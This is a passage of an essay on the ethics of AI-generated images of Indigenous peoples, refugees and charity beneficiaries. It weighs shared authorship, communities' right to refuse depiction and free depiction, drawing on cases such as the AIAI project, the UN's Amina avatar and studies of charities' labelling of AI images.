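The artists disliked most of the pictures and enjoyed making them anyway. Rauh, Pitman and De Berduccy (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Indigenous (Self-)Representation*, report that participants were enthusiastic about the control they had over how they represented themselves. This is fairly good evidence for the shared-authorship view, because it separates the value of taking part from the quality of the result. (The artists had volunteered for an AI project, so they were probably more open to the tool than their neighbours.)

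In January 2024 some of them met for five days in Maringá, in southern Brazil, with members of other Indigenous peoples, and wrote a manifesto. They asked for enforceable codes of ethics, overseen by Indigenous representatives whom the peoples choose themselves. They wanted Indigenous people to take part throughout the technology industry, from programming to phone design. They asked developers of generative AI to limit the use of data that Indigenous people had not authorized, and to design algorithms that do not stereotype or falsify their cultures. They wrote as individuals, and some, but not all, hold authority in their communities.

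The team then replaced Midjourney with a new tool. It planned for six of the artists to visit Leeds in March 2024 to help a collective of artist-technologists design the replacement. The tool runs offline and builds on Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download. An artist supplies pictures of, for example, textile patterns, faces or clothing. The software adjusts a version of the generator to fit them, and the artist can then write prompts that draw on those designs. Haylly Zamora Aray's chapter in the project's book is titled "From an Account of One's Own to a Model of One's Own".

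Stable Diffusion's developers had already trained it on an enormous number of pictures from the web, mostly without asking anyone. The artists therefore control what they add but not the original training, which is exactly what the manifesto criticizes. Rauh and colleagues also list some practical obstacles. Logins and passwords are designed for a single user, so they work badly for designs with several custodians. Internet connections are slow, and many participants look at the images on small, often broken phone screens.

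### Proposals for charities, and refugees' memories

Charities often illustrate their appeals with pictures of poor communities, and some have begun to generate these with AI. *Can community-led AI transform humanitarian communication?*, an article from Bond, a British network of development organisations, suggests that communities could make the pictures themselves. A women's cooperative in Bangladesh, for example, might train a model on photographs its members had taken. The article also proposes that a company such as Microsoft pay 50 community organisations to generate 500 images a week each for a year, at a cost of about £3 million.

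The Bond article expresses the hope that these pictures will change what commercial generators produce, and cites one test. In 2023 researchers asked Midjourney more than 300 times for Black African doctors treating white children, and it nearly always made the children Black. The article reports rerunning the same prompts in October 2024 with better results, but Midjourney had improved without the scheme. If accuracy were all that mattered, communities could perhaps leave the work to the developers, so the case for taking part has to rest on who decides what counts as a good picture.

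The scheme's pace is also a problem. Fifty groups each making 500 images a week would produce 1.3 million images in a year, for about £2.30 each. One person working full time on a group's quota would have less than five minutes per image, including any time spent discussing with the community whether it was right. A company can generate many images quickly without the community. At the speed of Microsoft's fastest Mage-Flow model, one graphics processor could produce the whole year's output in about nine days.

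Other projects begin with one person's memories. *Generative AI in Documentary Photography* (Martinez, Caramiaux and Fdili Alaoui, 2025) describes Synthetic Memories, in which the Barcelona studio Domestic Data Streamers conducts individual interviews and turns people's memories into images. *Exhibit A-i: The Refugee Account* does something similar for refugees who survived Australia's offshore detention centres, where nobody could document conditions as they happened.

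Shared authorship is much easier with one refugee's memory than with a whole people. The refugee witnessed an event that no camera recorded, and nobody else has a better claim to say what the picture should show, so no council needs to authorise it. The remaining difficulty is that viewers may take the image for a photograph. Martinez and colleagues interviewed six documentary photographers, who doubted that generated images could stand in for photographs of lived experience and worried that using them would damage a photographer's credibility. The photographers also saw some promise in letting community members show their own reality instead of relying on a photographer. The study did not interview the communities, so it reports only the photographers' hopes.

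### Who decides, who gets paid and who keeps the model

In N8 CIR's *Thea Pitman*, a profile for a research-computing network, Thea Pitman, who leads AIAI, says that the idea came from her colleague Tom Jackson and that three of the researchers discussed it in a Leeds pub in 2022. They picked Midjourney because one of them was playing around with it. So the researchers had decided to do the project, and which generator to use, before any of the artists joined.

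The AIAI team built a different tool after hearing the artists' criticism, so it would be unfair to say that the artists lent cover to decisions already taken. The book that followed, University of London Press' *Artificial Intelligence, Art and Indigeneity* (2026), has six chapters by Indigenous artists and writers under their own names, in Spanish or Portuguese as well as English. But Pitman wrote the opening chapters on context and method, and another researcher wrote the conclusion. The charge of lending cover better fits a company that invites a few artists to try a finished product and announces that it has consulted them. The important questions are how much participants can still change when they join and whether they can stop the release.

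Communities that share in the decisions don't necessarily share in the money. University of Leeds' *AIAI* values that project at £56,000, and University of Leeds' *INDIGENIA* lists £50,000 for the sister project that held the Maringá meeting. Those are small budgets for work on two continents, and Pitman was the principal investigator on both projects. The Bond article suggests sponsored access to AI tools and raises the question of who would choose and train the communities, but doesn't discuss wages. The Mutitjulu community, by contrast, has received a share of the takings from the film about Uluru.

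Owning the images may not be worth much. The US Copyright Office holds that writing a prompt does not by itself make someone the author of the resulting image, although Potiguara regards the person and the software as co-authors. The trained model is more valuable, because anyone with a copy can generate new textiles in a weaver's style indefinitely. A community that contributes its designs therefore needs to control the model file as well as the images. An offline tool makes that possible, but the AIAI participants use theirs remotely through a shared computer.

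Cardona-Rivera, Alladin and colleagues, in *Indigenous Futures in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, call the underlying problem the paradox of participation. If Indigenous communities share data so that a generator can represent their lives, they lose control over it. If they don't, the generator keeps its Western bias. A private model like AIAI's solves only the first half of this dilemma, because the artists keep control of their designs but Midjourney's other users still get the unsmiling children.

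Joint work also takes time, and the best examples took a lot. Rouch spent seven years on *The Lion Hunters*, and Worth and Adair's students needed a summer to make a handful of short films. A community could plausibly spend that long on a training set or on the rules for tuning a generator, because a deployer does those things only occasionally, but it cannot spend even five minutes on each picture that millions of users request. Those users write their prompts alone, and some will ask for things the community would never have agreed to make.

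## The view that communities may refuse to be depicted

Better workshops and a larger share of the money improve the terms on which a community is depicted, but shared authorship does little for communities that don't want to be depicted, or don't want certain things about themselves shown, on any terms. On this view, communities have no obligation to let outsiders see them depicted, however inclusive the process.

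On this view, asking a community for permission means accepting a refusal. A film-maker who keeps revising the plan and coming back until someone agrees isn't letting the community refuse. Outsiders' curiosity, even when sincere and well funded, doesn't oblige a community to be depicted. Around 1900 the villagers of Oberammergau in Germany repeatedly turned down large sums from people who wanted pictures of their Passion Play, as Holman (1996) recounts in *Photography as Social and Economic Exchange*. Few people would say that the villagers had to justify themselves. Governments refuse too, and Australian Photography (2013) notes that photographing a defence installation is illegal. But a government can cite security, so the villagers are the better comparison for a people that simply wants to keep its ceremonies out of pictures.

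### How much a refusal rules out

Most refusals concern particular content. The American anthropologist Eric Michaels went to Yuendumu in the 1980s to study the arrival of television, and helped Warlpiri people there make their own. In a primer on picture-taking in traditional Aboriginal areas, he warned against showing secret or restricted stories, songs, dances and designs, including indirect references to secret knowledge about the landscape. He noted that relatives may need to avoid the image or voice of someone who has died, and that places a European takes to be public may be private. He also warned that pictures can turn Aboriginal people into exotic others. This last warning is much vaguer than the rest, because an elder can say whether a design is secret, while almost any picture could be exotic to somebody.

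Some of these restrictions depend on who is looking or who is present. Along the Canning Stock Route, a desert track in Western Australia, certain sacred pools are open only to men and other sites only to women. The route's Traditional Owners say that magazines and websites have published photographs of women swimming in the men's pools and men drinking at the women's sites. They accept that most photographers didn't know about the restrictions, and ask for written approval before anyone publishes.

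A community can also refuse particular makers. A photography guide from Canon that quotes First Nations photographers advises outsiders to let First Nations people document their own stories, because no amount of learning will give an outsider their perspective. The guide also recommends consultation, so it does not tell outsiders to stay away entirely. Refusing outside makers has become more practical as communities have gained their own cameras. Ginsburg's *Indigenous Media* dates the first film directed by an Aboriginal woman, Essie Coffey's *My Survival as an Aboriginal*, to 1979.

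A community's objection to one method of depiction may also apply to others, and this is easy to miss. In 1879 a United States government expedition brought a photographer, John Hillers, to Zuni Pueblo in New Mexico. The ethnographer Matilda Coxe Stevenson, who was with him, wrote that most people strongly opposed having their masks and rituals "carried away on paper". Hillers therefore took few pictures of the ceremonies, and Stevenson secretly sketched the altars and masks in colour. She acted as though the Zuni had refused only photography, but the objection she recorded applied equally to sketches.

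To refuse generated images as such, a community would need an objection that still applies when a picture is respectful and shows nothing restricted. The Indigenous artists who asked whether a Midjourney picture could have a soul raised such an objection, although they went on making pictures. Another possible objection is that the generator learned from photographs that nobody agreed to provide. A community could consistently let a newspaper photograph this year's festival and refuse a generated picture of next year's.

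The Hopi of northern Arizona come closest to refusing all outside depiction. They forbid visitors to photograph, film, record or sketch in their villages. The ban on sketching closes the loophole that Stevenson used at Zuni. But these rules apply only to visitors, so someone who has never been there can still draw a Hopi village from what they remember of a book.

### Pictures that already exist

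Archives have had to decide what to do with pictures that a community would have refused. Hudson (2006) describes in *Cultural Institutions, Law and Indigenous Knowledge* how outside researchers created much of the ethnographic material in Australian collections, often without adequate consent. Some people had shared knowledge on the understanding that nobody would publish it. Some items fall under restrictions like those Michaels listed.

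Such material can be restricted without being hidden from everyone. Indigenous people made up about 1% of users of the library at AIATSIS, Australia's national institute for Indigenous studies, in the early 1990s and about 75% by 2004. They were looking for their own families, languages and land. A sensible restriction would help them find photographs while making it harder for strangers to reproduce the images on products such as calendars.

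Holman wrote in 1996 that Zuni's governor and tribal council were about to ask museums to restrict scholars' and commercial users' access to photographs of religious ceremonies. He found no evidence that photographers had coerced Zuni people, and he thinks it patronising to treat them as passive victims. Some posed for money, and one woman in the 1920s held on to a tourist's wife until she got her quarter. Holman takes the request seriously because he thinks the permission behind the museums' pictures came from someone without the authority to give it. The governor in 1879 had allowed photography as a diplomatic concession to Washington, but the religious leaders thought he had no right to use ceremonies for that purpose.

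Some scholars reject such restrictions. *W.H. Boorne's Photos of the Medicine Lodge Ceremony* discusses photographs from 1887 that helped make self-sacrificial piercing the symbol of the whole Sun Dance. The essay calls removing them from scholarly scrutiny "presentism", or judging the past by today's standards. That is a fair objection to destroying the photographs or barring historians from them, but a much weaker one to keeping them off postcards, particularly since the essay concedes that people have used them out of context.

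Communities also change their minds. Deger reports in *Potent Images* that when she first visited the Yolngu settlement of Gapuwiyak in northern Australia, in the early 1990s, people told her to destroy or hide every photograph of a person who had died, because looking at one might make a relative sick. Ten years later, mourners were asking for photographs straight away, framing them and taping them to their phones. Some older people disapproved, so their relatives kept the pictures out of their sight. An archive that still followed the earlier rule would have kept mourners from pictures they badly wanted.

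### Simpson, Tuck and Yang, and Glissant

Refusal also has a theoretical literature, most of it about research and writing rather than pictures. Simpson's *On Ethnographic Refusal* (2007) discusses Kahnawake, the Mohawk community in Quebec to which she belongs. For generations, Canadian law stripped Indian women of their legal status when they married outsiders. Canada reversed this in the 1980s and let each reserve decide its own membership. Kahnawake's elected government devised a code that required 50% Indian ancestry, and nearly everyone argued about it.

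Simpson interviewed a man who had always lived in the Mohawk community but was not a member of it. He kept telling her that nobody seemed to know how the rules worked. She took this to mean that they both knew and should leave the subject alone, so she kept the details of his family's situation, and of her own, out of the article. Ethnographic refusal means deciding what readers need to know and declining to write the rest. Simpson asked herself, "Can I do this and still come home", and would stop before a revelation caused harm or weakened the standing that Mohawk people had won in how others portray them.

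Simpson did not claim that Mohawk politics is off limits. In a later essay, *Consent's Revenge*, she still refuses to tell the internal story of her people's struggle but agrees to tell the story of the constraints on them. A reviewer for Allegra Laboratory denied that such omissions make her book incomplete, and told readers to learn from more people. Her refusal is also a decision about her own writing, which is very different from a council forbidding someone else to write.

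Tuck and Yang, in *R-Words*, extended the idea to social research in general. They hold that universities invite oppressed people to speak mainly about their pain, that there is some knowledge universities don't deserve, and that research is often not what a community needs. They also challenge the shared-authorship view, arguing that it is a mistake to assume participation settles questions of voyeurism and representation. Young people who join a research project may make their own losses its subject. The same could happen in a workshop where refugees write the prompts, if the charity paying for it wants pictures of suffering.

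Tuck and Yang say that people should pass stories on, especially to those they love, but that not every story should become data. They offer no general framework for refusal because "all refusal is particular", and they warn against detaching Indigenous ideas of sovereignty from the struggles that produced them. Refugees or blind people in Kenya may have good reasons to refuse to be depicted, but they would have to give their own.

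The widest claim comes from Édouard Glissant, a poet and philosopher from Martinique. In *For Opacity*, Glissant objects to the habit of understanding people by placing them on one's own scale, which leaves out whatever the scale can't measure. He demands a right to opacity, meaning a right not to be reduced in this way. He thinks people can work with others, like what they do and feel solidarity with them without fully understanding them. An image generator that returns a typical Aboriginal man on request is a fairly literal example of that habit.

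Glissant wanted cultures to meet and change one another, not to seclude themselves. He also claimed the right to opacity for everyone, so a member of a community could assert it against her own elders. Critical Legal Thinking's *Édouard Glissant* (2023) interprets the right as placing a duty on majorities to respect practices they don't understand, in daily life as well as in law. According to *The Politics of Édouard Glissant's Right to Opacity* (2019), opacity is something people achieve politically, not a protection that a population has automatically. BAK's *Informatic Opacity* applies the idea to digital technology and expresses hope for tools that would express opacity instead of removing it. These arguments give others a reason to listen when a community asks not to be depicted, but they don't give the community a veto.

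### The hardest cases

Suppose adults in a community are abusing children, and its council asks reporters to stay away. Tuck and Yang distinguish between people, who may refuse, and power, which deserves scrutiny even though those who hold it will never consent. A council that protects abusers is exercising power, so its refusal shouldn't count, though the children's still does. Reporters also have reason to be careful about everyone else in the community. ABC's *Cultural Protocols*, guidance from Australia's national broadcaster, cites a 1990 inquiry at which Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people were said to see television as helping to sustain racism against them. A reporter can name an official and describe what he did without filming the children or a ceremony.

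This argument gives little support to AI-generated depictions. A photograph or a witness can help establish that abuse took place, but a generated picture of a frightened child in a named community is not evidence of abuse, and it may make viewers suspicious of every family there. The main exception is pictures made from survivors' testimony, such as those based on the accounts of refugees held offshore by Australia.

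Some community members want to be depicted. In 2002 Bill Neidjie, an elder of the Bunitj clan in northern Australia, was dying and realised that much of his culture's ceremony would die with him. According to Moving Image Archive News' *A Secret Ceremony, Preserved on Film*, he broke with tradition so that others could learn from it, and AIATSIS now holds footage of his funerary rites. An official there said this was proper only because of who he was. A younger man without Neidjie's standing might have been refused the same wish. He would have a real grievance, but the rites belong to other people as well, and he could still pose for a portrait, as some Zuni men did for tourists.

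Humiliating pictures from the past are harder to deal with. Hudson describes an argument over whether archives should put documents about massacres and photographs of degraded Aboriginal people on the web. One side says the public should know what happened, while the other says families shouldn't have to see nameless relatives displayed again. Tuck and Yang admire Ken Gonzales-Day's *Erased Lynching* series, in which the artist removed the victim and the ropes from old photographs of lynchings in California and the American Southwest. The crowd remains, laughing and pointing at nothing. The series powerfully depicts the killers without showing the dead. But it works because the original photographs survive, and anyone who denied that the lynchings happened would have to be shown the originals.

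A community's wish not to be drawn shouldn't prevent a cartoon of its corrupt chairman, because the cartoon is a way of scrutinising power. A cartoonist can also usually mock the chairman's religion without reproducing a design the community keeps secret. A refusal of all outside depiction is too broad because it would forbid both cartoons.

Leaders may also refuse on behalf of members who disagree with them. The man Simpson interviewed thought Kahnawake's membership rules were unfair and wanted to know more about them. Simpson published his complaint and withheld only the family details. If the council had controlled what she published, readers might never have heard from him. Holman's history describes the reverse problem at Zuni, where the governor gave permission and the people objected. Both cases are reasons to distrust a refusal or a permission that comes from a single office.

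The best reply to these cases is to limit the right to content that the group itself restricts. Outsiders would then be asked to keep only rules that members already keep, such as those that require Yolngu relatives to avoid a photograph or bar Aboriginal men from a women's site. Such rules are hard to invent in the middle of a scandal, and they leave reporters, historians and cartoonists plenty of room. But refugees and many other groups have no such body of rules. The limited right also would not cover a generated face, which no custom restricts, and many of the people who objected to Bush Legend objected to the face.

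### Refusing a picture that needs no camera

Communities that refuse to be depicted have usually relied on controlling a place. The Regional and Remote Aboriginal Children and Services Support Unit (2006), in advice for services in Australia's Northern Territory, explained that privacy law does not bind tourists because they are not organisations. It told communities that didn't want photographs to put up a sign. Someone using AI to generate a picture of the community from another country would not see that sign.

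Stevenson had to see a Zuni altar before she could sketch it. A generator has only what other people have recorded, so it can reveal a restricted ceremony only if a picture or description of that ceremony has already reached the training data. Archives and publishers can therefore still help by keeping restricted material away from developers. If someone asks for a secret ceremony that the generator has no record of, it will make one up. This wrongs the community in a different way, by presenting an invention as its religion, and members can't correct the picture in detail without revealing what the real ceremony looks like.

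AI generation also changes the rules about depicting the dead. Deger found that Yolngu people had treated a photograph as retaining a trace of the person in it. An invented face retains nobody's trace, so this reason for refusing it does not apply unless the face resembles someone who has died, which was Corey Tutt's worry. Explaining how the software works is unlikely to comfort someone who recognises a dead brother in a generated picture.

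The problem of invented members arose in film before generative AI. Peter Weir's thriller *Witness* (1985) is set among the Amish, a Christian people in Pennsylvania and elsewhere who generally object to posing for photographs. Actors played the Amish characters, so no Amish person could prevent the depiction by refusing to pose. A committee that defends Amish religious freedom called for a boycott, fearing that the film would bring tourists with cameras onto Amish farms, and the state's governor agreed not to promote Amish communities as film locations. The refusal came too late to affect *Witness*, but the governor could influence later productions. For generated pictures, the nearest equivalent to the governor is the deployer, if it is willing and able to block them.

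How much a refusal affects other people depends on what the community asks the deployer to block. The Hopi can close a village to cameras without affecting anyone else, but blocking images of every invented person who looks Hopi would also affect Hopi people who want such images and people from other groups who look similar.

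## The view that no permission is needed if nobody is deceived

On the view that depiction should be free, anyone may make a picture of an invented member of any community without asking permission, provided that viewers know what they are looking at and nobody uses it to harass people or stir up hatred. A Hopi illustrator and a novelist in Ohio who wanted a picture of her Hopi detective would both be right to complain if an image generator blocked their requests.

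This view holds that consent protects the person depicted. A woman's consent to a photograph matters because the photograph shows her, and it can reveal where she was, embarrass her, or reach people she would never have let see it. Jarren, the AI-generated presenter of Bush Legend, has no privacy to lose and no relatives to upset. Since he isn't a real person, the argument goes, nobody's consent is missing.

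Opponents can reply that Jarren's face came from photographs of real people. Defenders answer that a painter's invented faces also come from faces the painter has seen, and that what matters is whether the result is recognisably a real person. They can accept that a user needs permission to generate a named person, or a face that a family would take for a dead brother's. The comparison with painters is weaker for training, since no painter learns by copying a billion pictures. But someone can think that developers owe something to the people in those pictures and that users may still depict whomever they like.

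Custom also supports this view. Novelists, satirists, historians and teachers have always depicted groups without asking their permission. Shakespeare didn't ask Jews for permission to write Shylock, and directors have since used the character both to stir up contempt for Jews and to show what that contempt does to them. A permission rule would have stopped both kinds of production. A satirist who needed her targets' permission could publish little. A medical lecturer who wants to show a rash on dark skin, but whose patients would rather not appear on a slide, could use a generated picture if it is accurate. It's hard to say which community she should ask.

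Someone would also have to exercise the veto on a community's behalf. If Iranians as a group could refuse depictions, their government would claim to speak for them. If Catholics could, the bishops might forbid a picture of a woman saying Mass, even though some Catholics would like to see one. Defenders of free depiction accept that communities have wishes and that decent people usually respect them, but they think the proper remedy for a bad depiction is criticism. The Amish committee that called for a boycott of *Witness* did what they recommend. It said what it thought of the film and left other people to decide whether to watch it.

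### Young's defence of cultural appropriation

The fullest philosophical support for this view comes from James O. Young's *Cultural Appropriation and the Arts* (2008). Young uses the term "subject appropriation" for cases where an artist from one culture depicts another culture or its members. Unlike a collector who takes a carving, such an artist leaves the other people everything they had, including the ability to depict themselves.

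Young distinguishes offence from harm, which includes misrepresentation, lost economic opportunities and invasions of privacy. Offence can be serious too, particularly when an outsider uses something sacred, and Young calls the worst kind "profound offence". But he doesn't think profound offence alone makes a work wrong. He also considers the work's social value, the artist's freedom of expression, whether the artist could limit when and where people encounter the work, and whether the offence is reasonable. He concludes that appropriation is wrongfully harmful or offensive less often than its critics suppose.

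Later, Nguyen and Strohl argued from group intimacy, and the philosopher Erich Matthes argued that appropriation adds to the oppression of disadvantaged cultures. Young (2021) argues in *New Objections to Cultural Appropriation in the Arts* that neither argument succeeds. If he is right about intimacy, the permission view loses one of its supporting arguments, though that argument did little to show that invented faces require permission.

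Young only partly supports defenders of free depiction. In the philosopher Nils-Hennes Stear's summary, Young holds that members of a dominant culture can do wrong by misrepresenting a weaker one, and also by taking something without the permission they should have obtained. A picture clearly labelled as AI-generated can still misrepresent a community, so anyone who relies on Young must accept that honesty about a picture's origin doesn't settle every question about it.

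His book is also about art. Charities ask for money on the strength of the facts in their appeals, which novelists don't do. If depicting a community without permission is defensible even for charities, it probably is for novelists too.

### What the remaining rules would forbid

Suppose a deployer adopted only the rules against deception, harassment and hate. Bush Legend would break the rule against deception, because its pages filtered out comments that mentioned AI. If every video had carried a plain label and the pages had used no such filters, Mason would not have owed anyone an apology on this view. The commenters would be responsible for the comments that praised Jarren while denigrating other Indigenous people, though the pages could have filtered out racist abuse as they did mentions of AI.

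Nearly everyone also accepts a ban on sexual images of children. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, argues that AI-generated child sexual abuse material normalises exploitation and fuels demand, even when there is no identifiable victim. This ban doesn't depend on deception, since labelling the images as AI-generated would not make them acceptable. So the claim that a generated figure is not a real person can't be a complete defence of a picture. Defenders can reply that this harm is grave and specific, unlike a group's hurt feelings about an invented wildlife presenter. That is true, but they are then arguing about how much a picture harms people who aren't in it.

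### Sparing real victims

Charities have the strongest practical reason to use invented people. A girl who escapes a forced marriage may agree at fifteen to appear on a poster and regret it at twenty, when the picture is still online. *The elephant in the room* (2024), an article on AI and global health images, lists protecting vulnerable people's anonymity among the reasons generated pictures appeal to health organisations.

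Consent to a real photograph may also mean less than the signed form suggests. Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues, in *Assembling a global health image*, interviewed 29 photographers who work for global health organisations. The photographers described a marketing approach that increasingly involves staging, re-enacting and enhancing stereotypical scenes. Organisations can still produce a signed form for such a picture, which is largely what current ethical guidance asks for, but the form is little evidence of how the photographer got the scene. A mother who depends on a clinic is also badly placed to refuse its photographer, and an image of an invented mother avoids that pressure.

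In 2023, Amnesty International illustrated police violence in Colombia with AI-generated images, including one of riot police gripping a screaming girl with a Colombian flag. It labelled the images and explained that it had not wanted to expose real protesters. This is a good reason, because police can use photographs of a protest to identify the people in them. But the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) describes an immediate backlash, mostly over the damage to Amnesty's credibility, and Amnesty soon withdrew the images. Amnesty was trying to show that the police violence had really happened, and anyone who wanted to deny it could now point to a picture of an invented scene.

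The children's charity Plan International used AI-generated images in a campaign against child marriage. According to DESIblitz, a British Asian news site, Plan said it did so to safeguard "the privacy and dignity of real girls". It has since adopted guidance that advises against using AI to depict individual children. Privacy is still a valid reason not to photograph a girl, but it doesn't determine what to show instead, because a charity can also hide her identity with a drawing, a silhouette or a picture of an empty classroom.

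The United Nations went further, with a video of AI-generated "re-enactments" of sexual violence in conflict. PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* reports that the UN took the video down after a newspaper asked about it. The protective argument is strongest here, because it would be indecent to ask a survivor to act out a rape for the camera. But no camera recorded these attacks either, so a viewer who mistakes a re-enactment for footage wrongly believes they have seen evidence. Documentary makers have long used actors for such scenes, usually in a style that makes the acting obvious.

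Peacekeeping staff must now follow the UN Department of Peace Operations' *DPO Standard Operating Procedure on the Use of AI-Generated Audiovisual Content* (2026), which covers when they may create, edit or share such material and includes a workflow for deciding whether a use is appropriate. In a two-page summary, *SOP on Use of AI-Generated Audiovisual Content* (2026), the department warns that generated content can mislead audiences, reinforce harmful stereotypes and undermine trust in the UN. Labelling content as AI-generated would not resolve the concern about stereotypes.

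### Amina and Abdalla

Two characters from a United Nations University institute are a clearer test of this view, because nobody who used them as intended was deceived. Albrecht (2025), in *Does the United Nations need agents?*, describes Ask Amina, a simulated refugee from the Metche camp in Chad, and Ask Abdalla, a fictional commander in the Rapid Support Forces, one of the sides in Sudan's civil war. Albrecht's team first used AI programs, which it called "anthropologist agents", to collect and organise material about the culture and the conflict. When a user asks a question, the software finds relevant passages in that material, and a language model uses them to write an answer in character, which a digital avatar speaks.

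A reporter from the technology news site 404 Media asked the avatar, Amina, how it had come to the camp. It answered that it had fled Al Junaynah in June 2023, that the journey was terrifying, and that it was now trying to keep its children safe.

UNU-CPR presented the pair as a way to start a conversation about responsible use, not as a ready solution. It suggested that such characters might help humanitarian organisations collect data, train staff and understand what communities need. A trainee who practises an interview on Amina before meeting real refugees spares them a clumsy first attempt. But an agency that asks Amina what the camp needs, instead of visiting, will get a mixture of information from documents it could have read and details the model made up.

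People who tried the avatars objected that refugees should speak for themselves, according to Briefly's *A United Nations research institute created an AI refugee avatar*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. A rule against deception can't explain that objection, because the website told users that the avatar Amina was an AI experiment, and Amina is not a likeness of any particular refugee. The avatar might protect the privacy of refugees in Metche, but that is a weak defence because some of them would gladly answer questions. The best defence of Amina is that it adds a voice without silencing anyone. That is true in a classroom, but not when an organisation with a limited budget consults the avatar instead of people in the camp.

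### "Poverty porn 2.0"

"Poverty porn" is a common term for pictures that use poor people's suffering to shock richer viewers, often into giving. *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era* (Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues, 2025), a two-page comment in *The Lancet Global Health*, called AI-generated images of this kind "poverty porn 2.0". Arsenii Alenichev, an anthropologist at the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp, has collected more than a hundred AI-generated images from social media campaigns against hunger and sexual violence. They include children huddled in muddy water and an African girl in a wedding dress with a tear on her cheek.

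Alenichev told the press that organisations are turning to synthetic images because they are cheap and "you don't need to bother with consent and everything". Defenders of free depiction say these images need no consent because they show no real person, but Alenichev suspects that some charities choose images without real people to avoid dealing with consent.

An act can be permissible and still have a shabby motive, but the motive matters when a charity's excuse is that it wants to protect someone. One way to check the excuse is to look at what the charity started from. If it interviewed a girl, made pictures from her account and changed her face, she benefited from the change. If someone in a head office typed "African child bride, crying", the picture protected nobody, because no girl was ever going to be exposed.

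Bracegirdle (2026), in *Charities Are Using AI Images. Most Haven’t Told Anyone*, argues that replacing a real person with a generated image does not protect them, because it substitutes a composite of decades of possibly biased pictures. Fairpicture's *Poverty Porn in the era of generative AI* rejects privacy as a justification altogether, and recommends commissioning local creators or using maps and diagrams. Bracegirdle runs a video production company for charities and Fairpicture supplies them with photography, so both would lose work to generators. Bracegirdle's claim is too strong, because a survivor whose face never appears on a poster is safer than one whose face does. But the composite does not protect the other people whom viewers will think it resembles.

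The stock photo sites sell these pictures openly. Joaquín Abela, chief executive of Freepik, one of the largest, said that customers drive the demand and that resisting it would be like "trying to dry the ocean". Benest (2025), in *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped*, concedes that the sites clearly label the pictures as AI, so buyers aren't deceived, and finds the trade more alarming for that reason. Anyone who thinks depiction needs no permission unless it deceives someone has to accept such a sale, though the label informs only the buyer, and donors depend on the charity to pass it on.

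Mark Hann largely agrees with these critics but also gives the best reply to them. He works for Mensen met een Missie, a Dutch peacebuilding charity that has chosen not to use AI images and hires photographers from the countries where it works. In *The ethics of using AI imagery*, he argues that generated pictures still shape ideas about who suffers and who helps. He also points out that small organisations in the Global South often can't afford original photography and that pictures of hardship can bring in more money, so a blanket condemnation might be high-handed. A village clinic that generates a picture of its own waiting room is in a very different position from a London agency that generates the same picture, because the clinic's staff know what the room looks like and will have to face the patients.

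### What labels do

The main evidence on disclosure labels comes from *Artificial Authenticity*, a study that David Girling and Deborah Adesina of the University of East Anglia published in March 2026. They collected 171 AI-generated images from 17 organisations, including Amnesty, Plan, the World Health Organization and WWF, and more than 400 public comments on the campaigns. Nearly 70% of the images looked like photographs. Poverty was the most common theme, with 51 images, followed by the environment with 35 and human rights with 32.

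The organisations had labelled about 85% of the images as AI-generated, but the labels did not prevent a backlash. Of the comments, 141 were about the ethics of AI or whether the images were authentic, and 122 criticised their technical quality. Only 80, fewer than a fifth, engaged with the cause. When a campaign disclosed nothing, commenters examined the pictures and argued over whether they were real.

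These figures support less than people have concluded from them. The comments came from public social media threads, and 400 comments on 171 images is between two and three per image, so a few controversial campaigns may account for many of them. The commenters were not a sample of donors, yet the researchers conclude that donors often put their own wish for an "authentic witness" above a beneficiary's privacy. The researchers did not look at comments on ordinary photographs, and many of those also ignore the cause. They also didn't measure donations, so a widely mocked campaign could still have raised more money than usual.

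Labels are meant to tell viewers how a picture was made. The commenters who attacked labelled images for being AI-generated knew that they were AI-generated, so in those cases the labels had probably worked, even though they didn't win approval. This is a problem for a charity that hoped a caption would protect its reputation, but it isn't an objection to free depiction, which requires only that viewers aren't deceived.

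The study also does not show that a label can replace consent, because nobody in it asked the communities depicted. A label informs the viewer, while a consent process gives the people depicted a chance to change the picture or stop it. If a Bangladeshi mother thinks that a generated image of a Bangladeshi mother makes women like her look helpless, a caption that says "created with AI" does not help her. Defenders of free depiction will say that she was never owed a veto, so there is no consent requirement for a label to replace. But charities are mistaken if they accept that communities should have a say and then offer a label instead.

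In a larger survey, the polling company YouGov asked 2,097 people in the UK about charities and AI, as reported in Civil Society's *Public mostly opposed to charities using AI for personalised appeals, survey finds* (2026). Using AI to draft fundraising emails or images was opposed by 45%. Opposition rose to 69%, with 12% in favour, for using AI to create fictional stories or images of the types of people a charity helps. It fell to 44%, with 31% in favour, for AI-written stories based on real people's experiences and checked by a person. The questions differ in more than one way, so the comparison is rough, but people seem to object more to invented beneficiaries than to the use of AI.

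Many charities don't label their AI images. Bracegirdle's company surveyed 116 people and interviewed eleven charity communications staff. More than half of those using AI images were not labelling them, and 94% were unclear about their obligations. Unlabelled use was especially common in smaller organisations. The most common reason given for using AI was to protect beneficiaries' privacy. The East Anglia study found a much higher labelling rate, 85%, perhaps because it collected images that the researchers could identify as AI-generated, which is easiest when there is a label.

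She was more shocked by how charities treat real photographs. Staff used AI tools to extend the edges of pictures, change the lighting and remove backgrounds, and didn't count any of this as using AI. The person in the photograph had agreed to a particular use of a particular picture, but not to the alteration, and almost certainly not to having their face uploaded to software whose maker might train on it. The argument that a generated figure is nobody doesn't apply here, because the picture shows a real person.

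### Rules that charities have chosen

Charities have mostly written stricter rules than this view requires. Gavi's *Real stories deserve real images* explains that the vaccine alliance's policy bans AI for depictions of reality but allows it for abstract illustration and non-realistic animation. Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines, has added an AI section to its image policy, under a principle that representations of people should be equitable and accurate and counter stereotypes.

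Bond's *Artificial authenticity*, a summary of the East Anglia research for British development organisations, recommends moving away from photorealism, since images that look like photographs attract the most scrutiny. This is good advice even for someone who thinks no permission is needed, because a drawing of a refugee camp is still recognisable as a drawing after a screenshot has cut off its caption. Bond also advises charities to involve the people represented in shaping the prompts and approving the final images. This recommendation follows from the shared-authorship view, and the comments in the study neither support nor undermine it.

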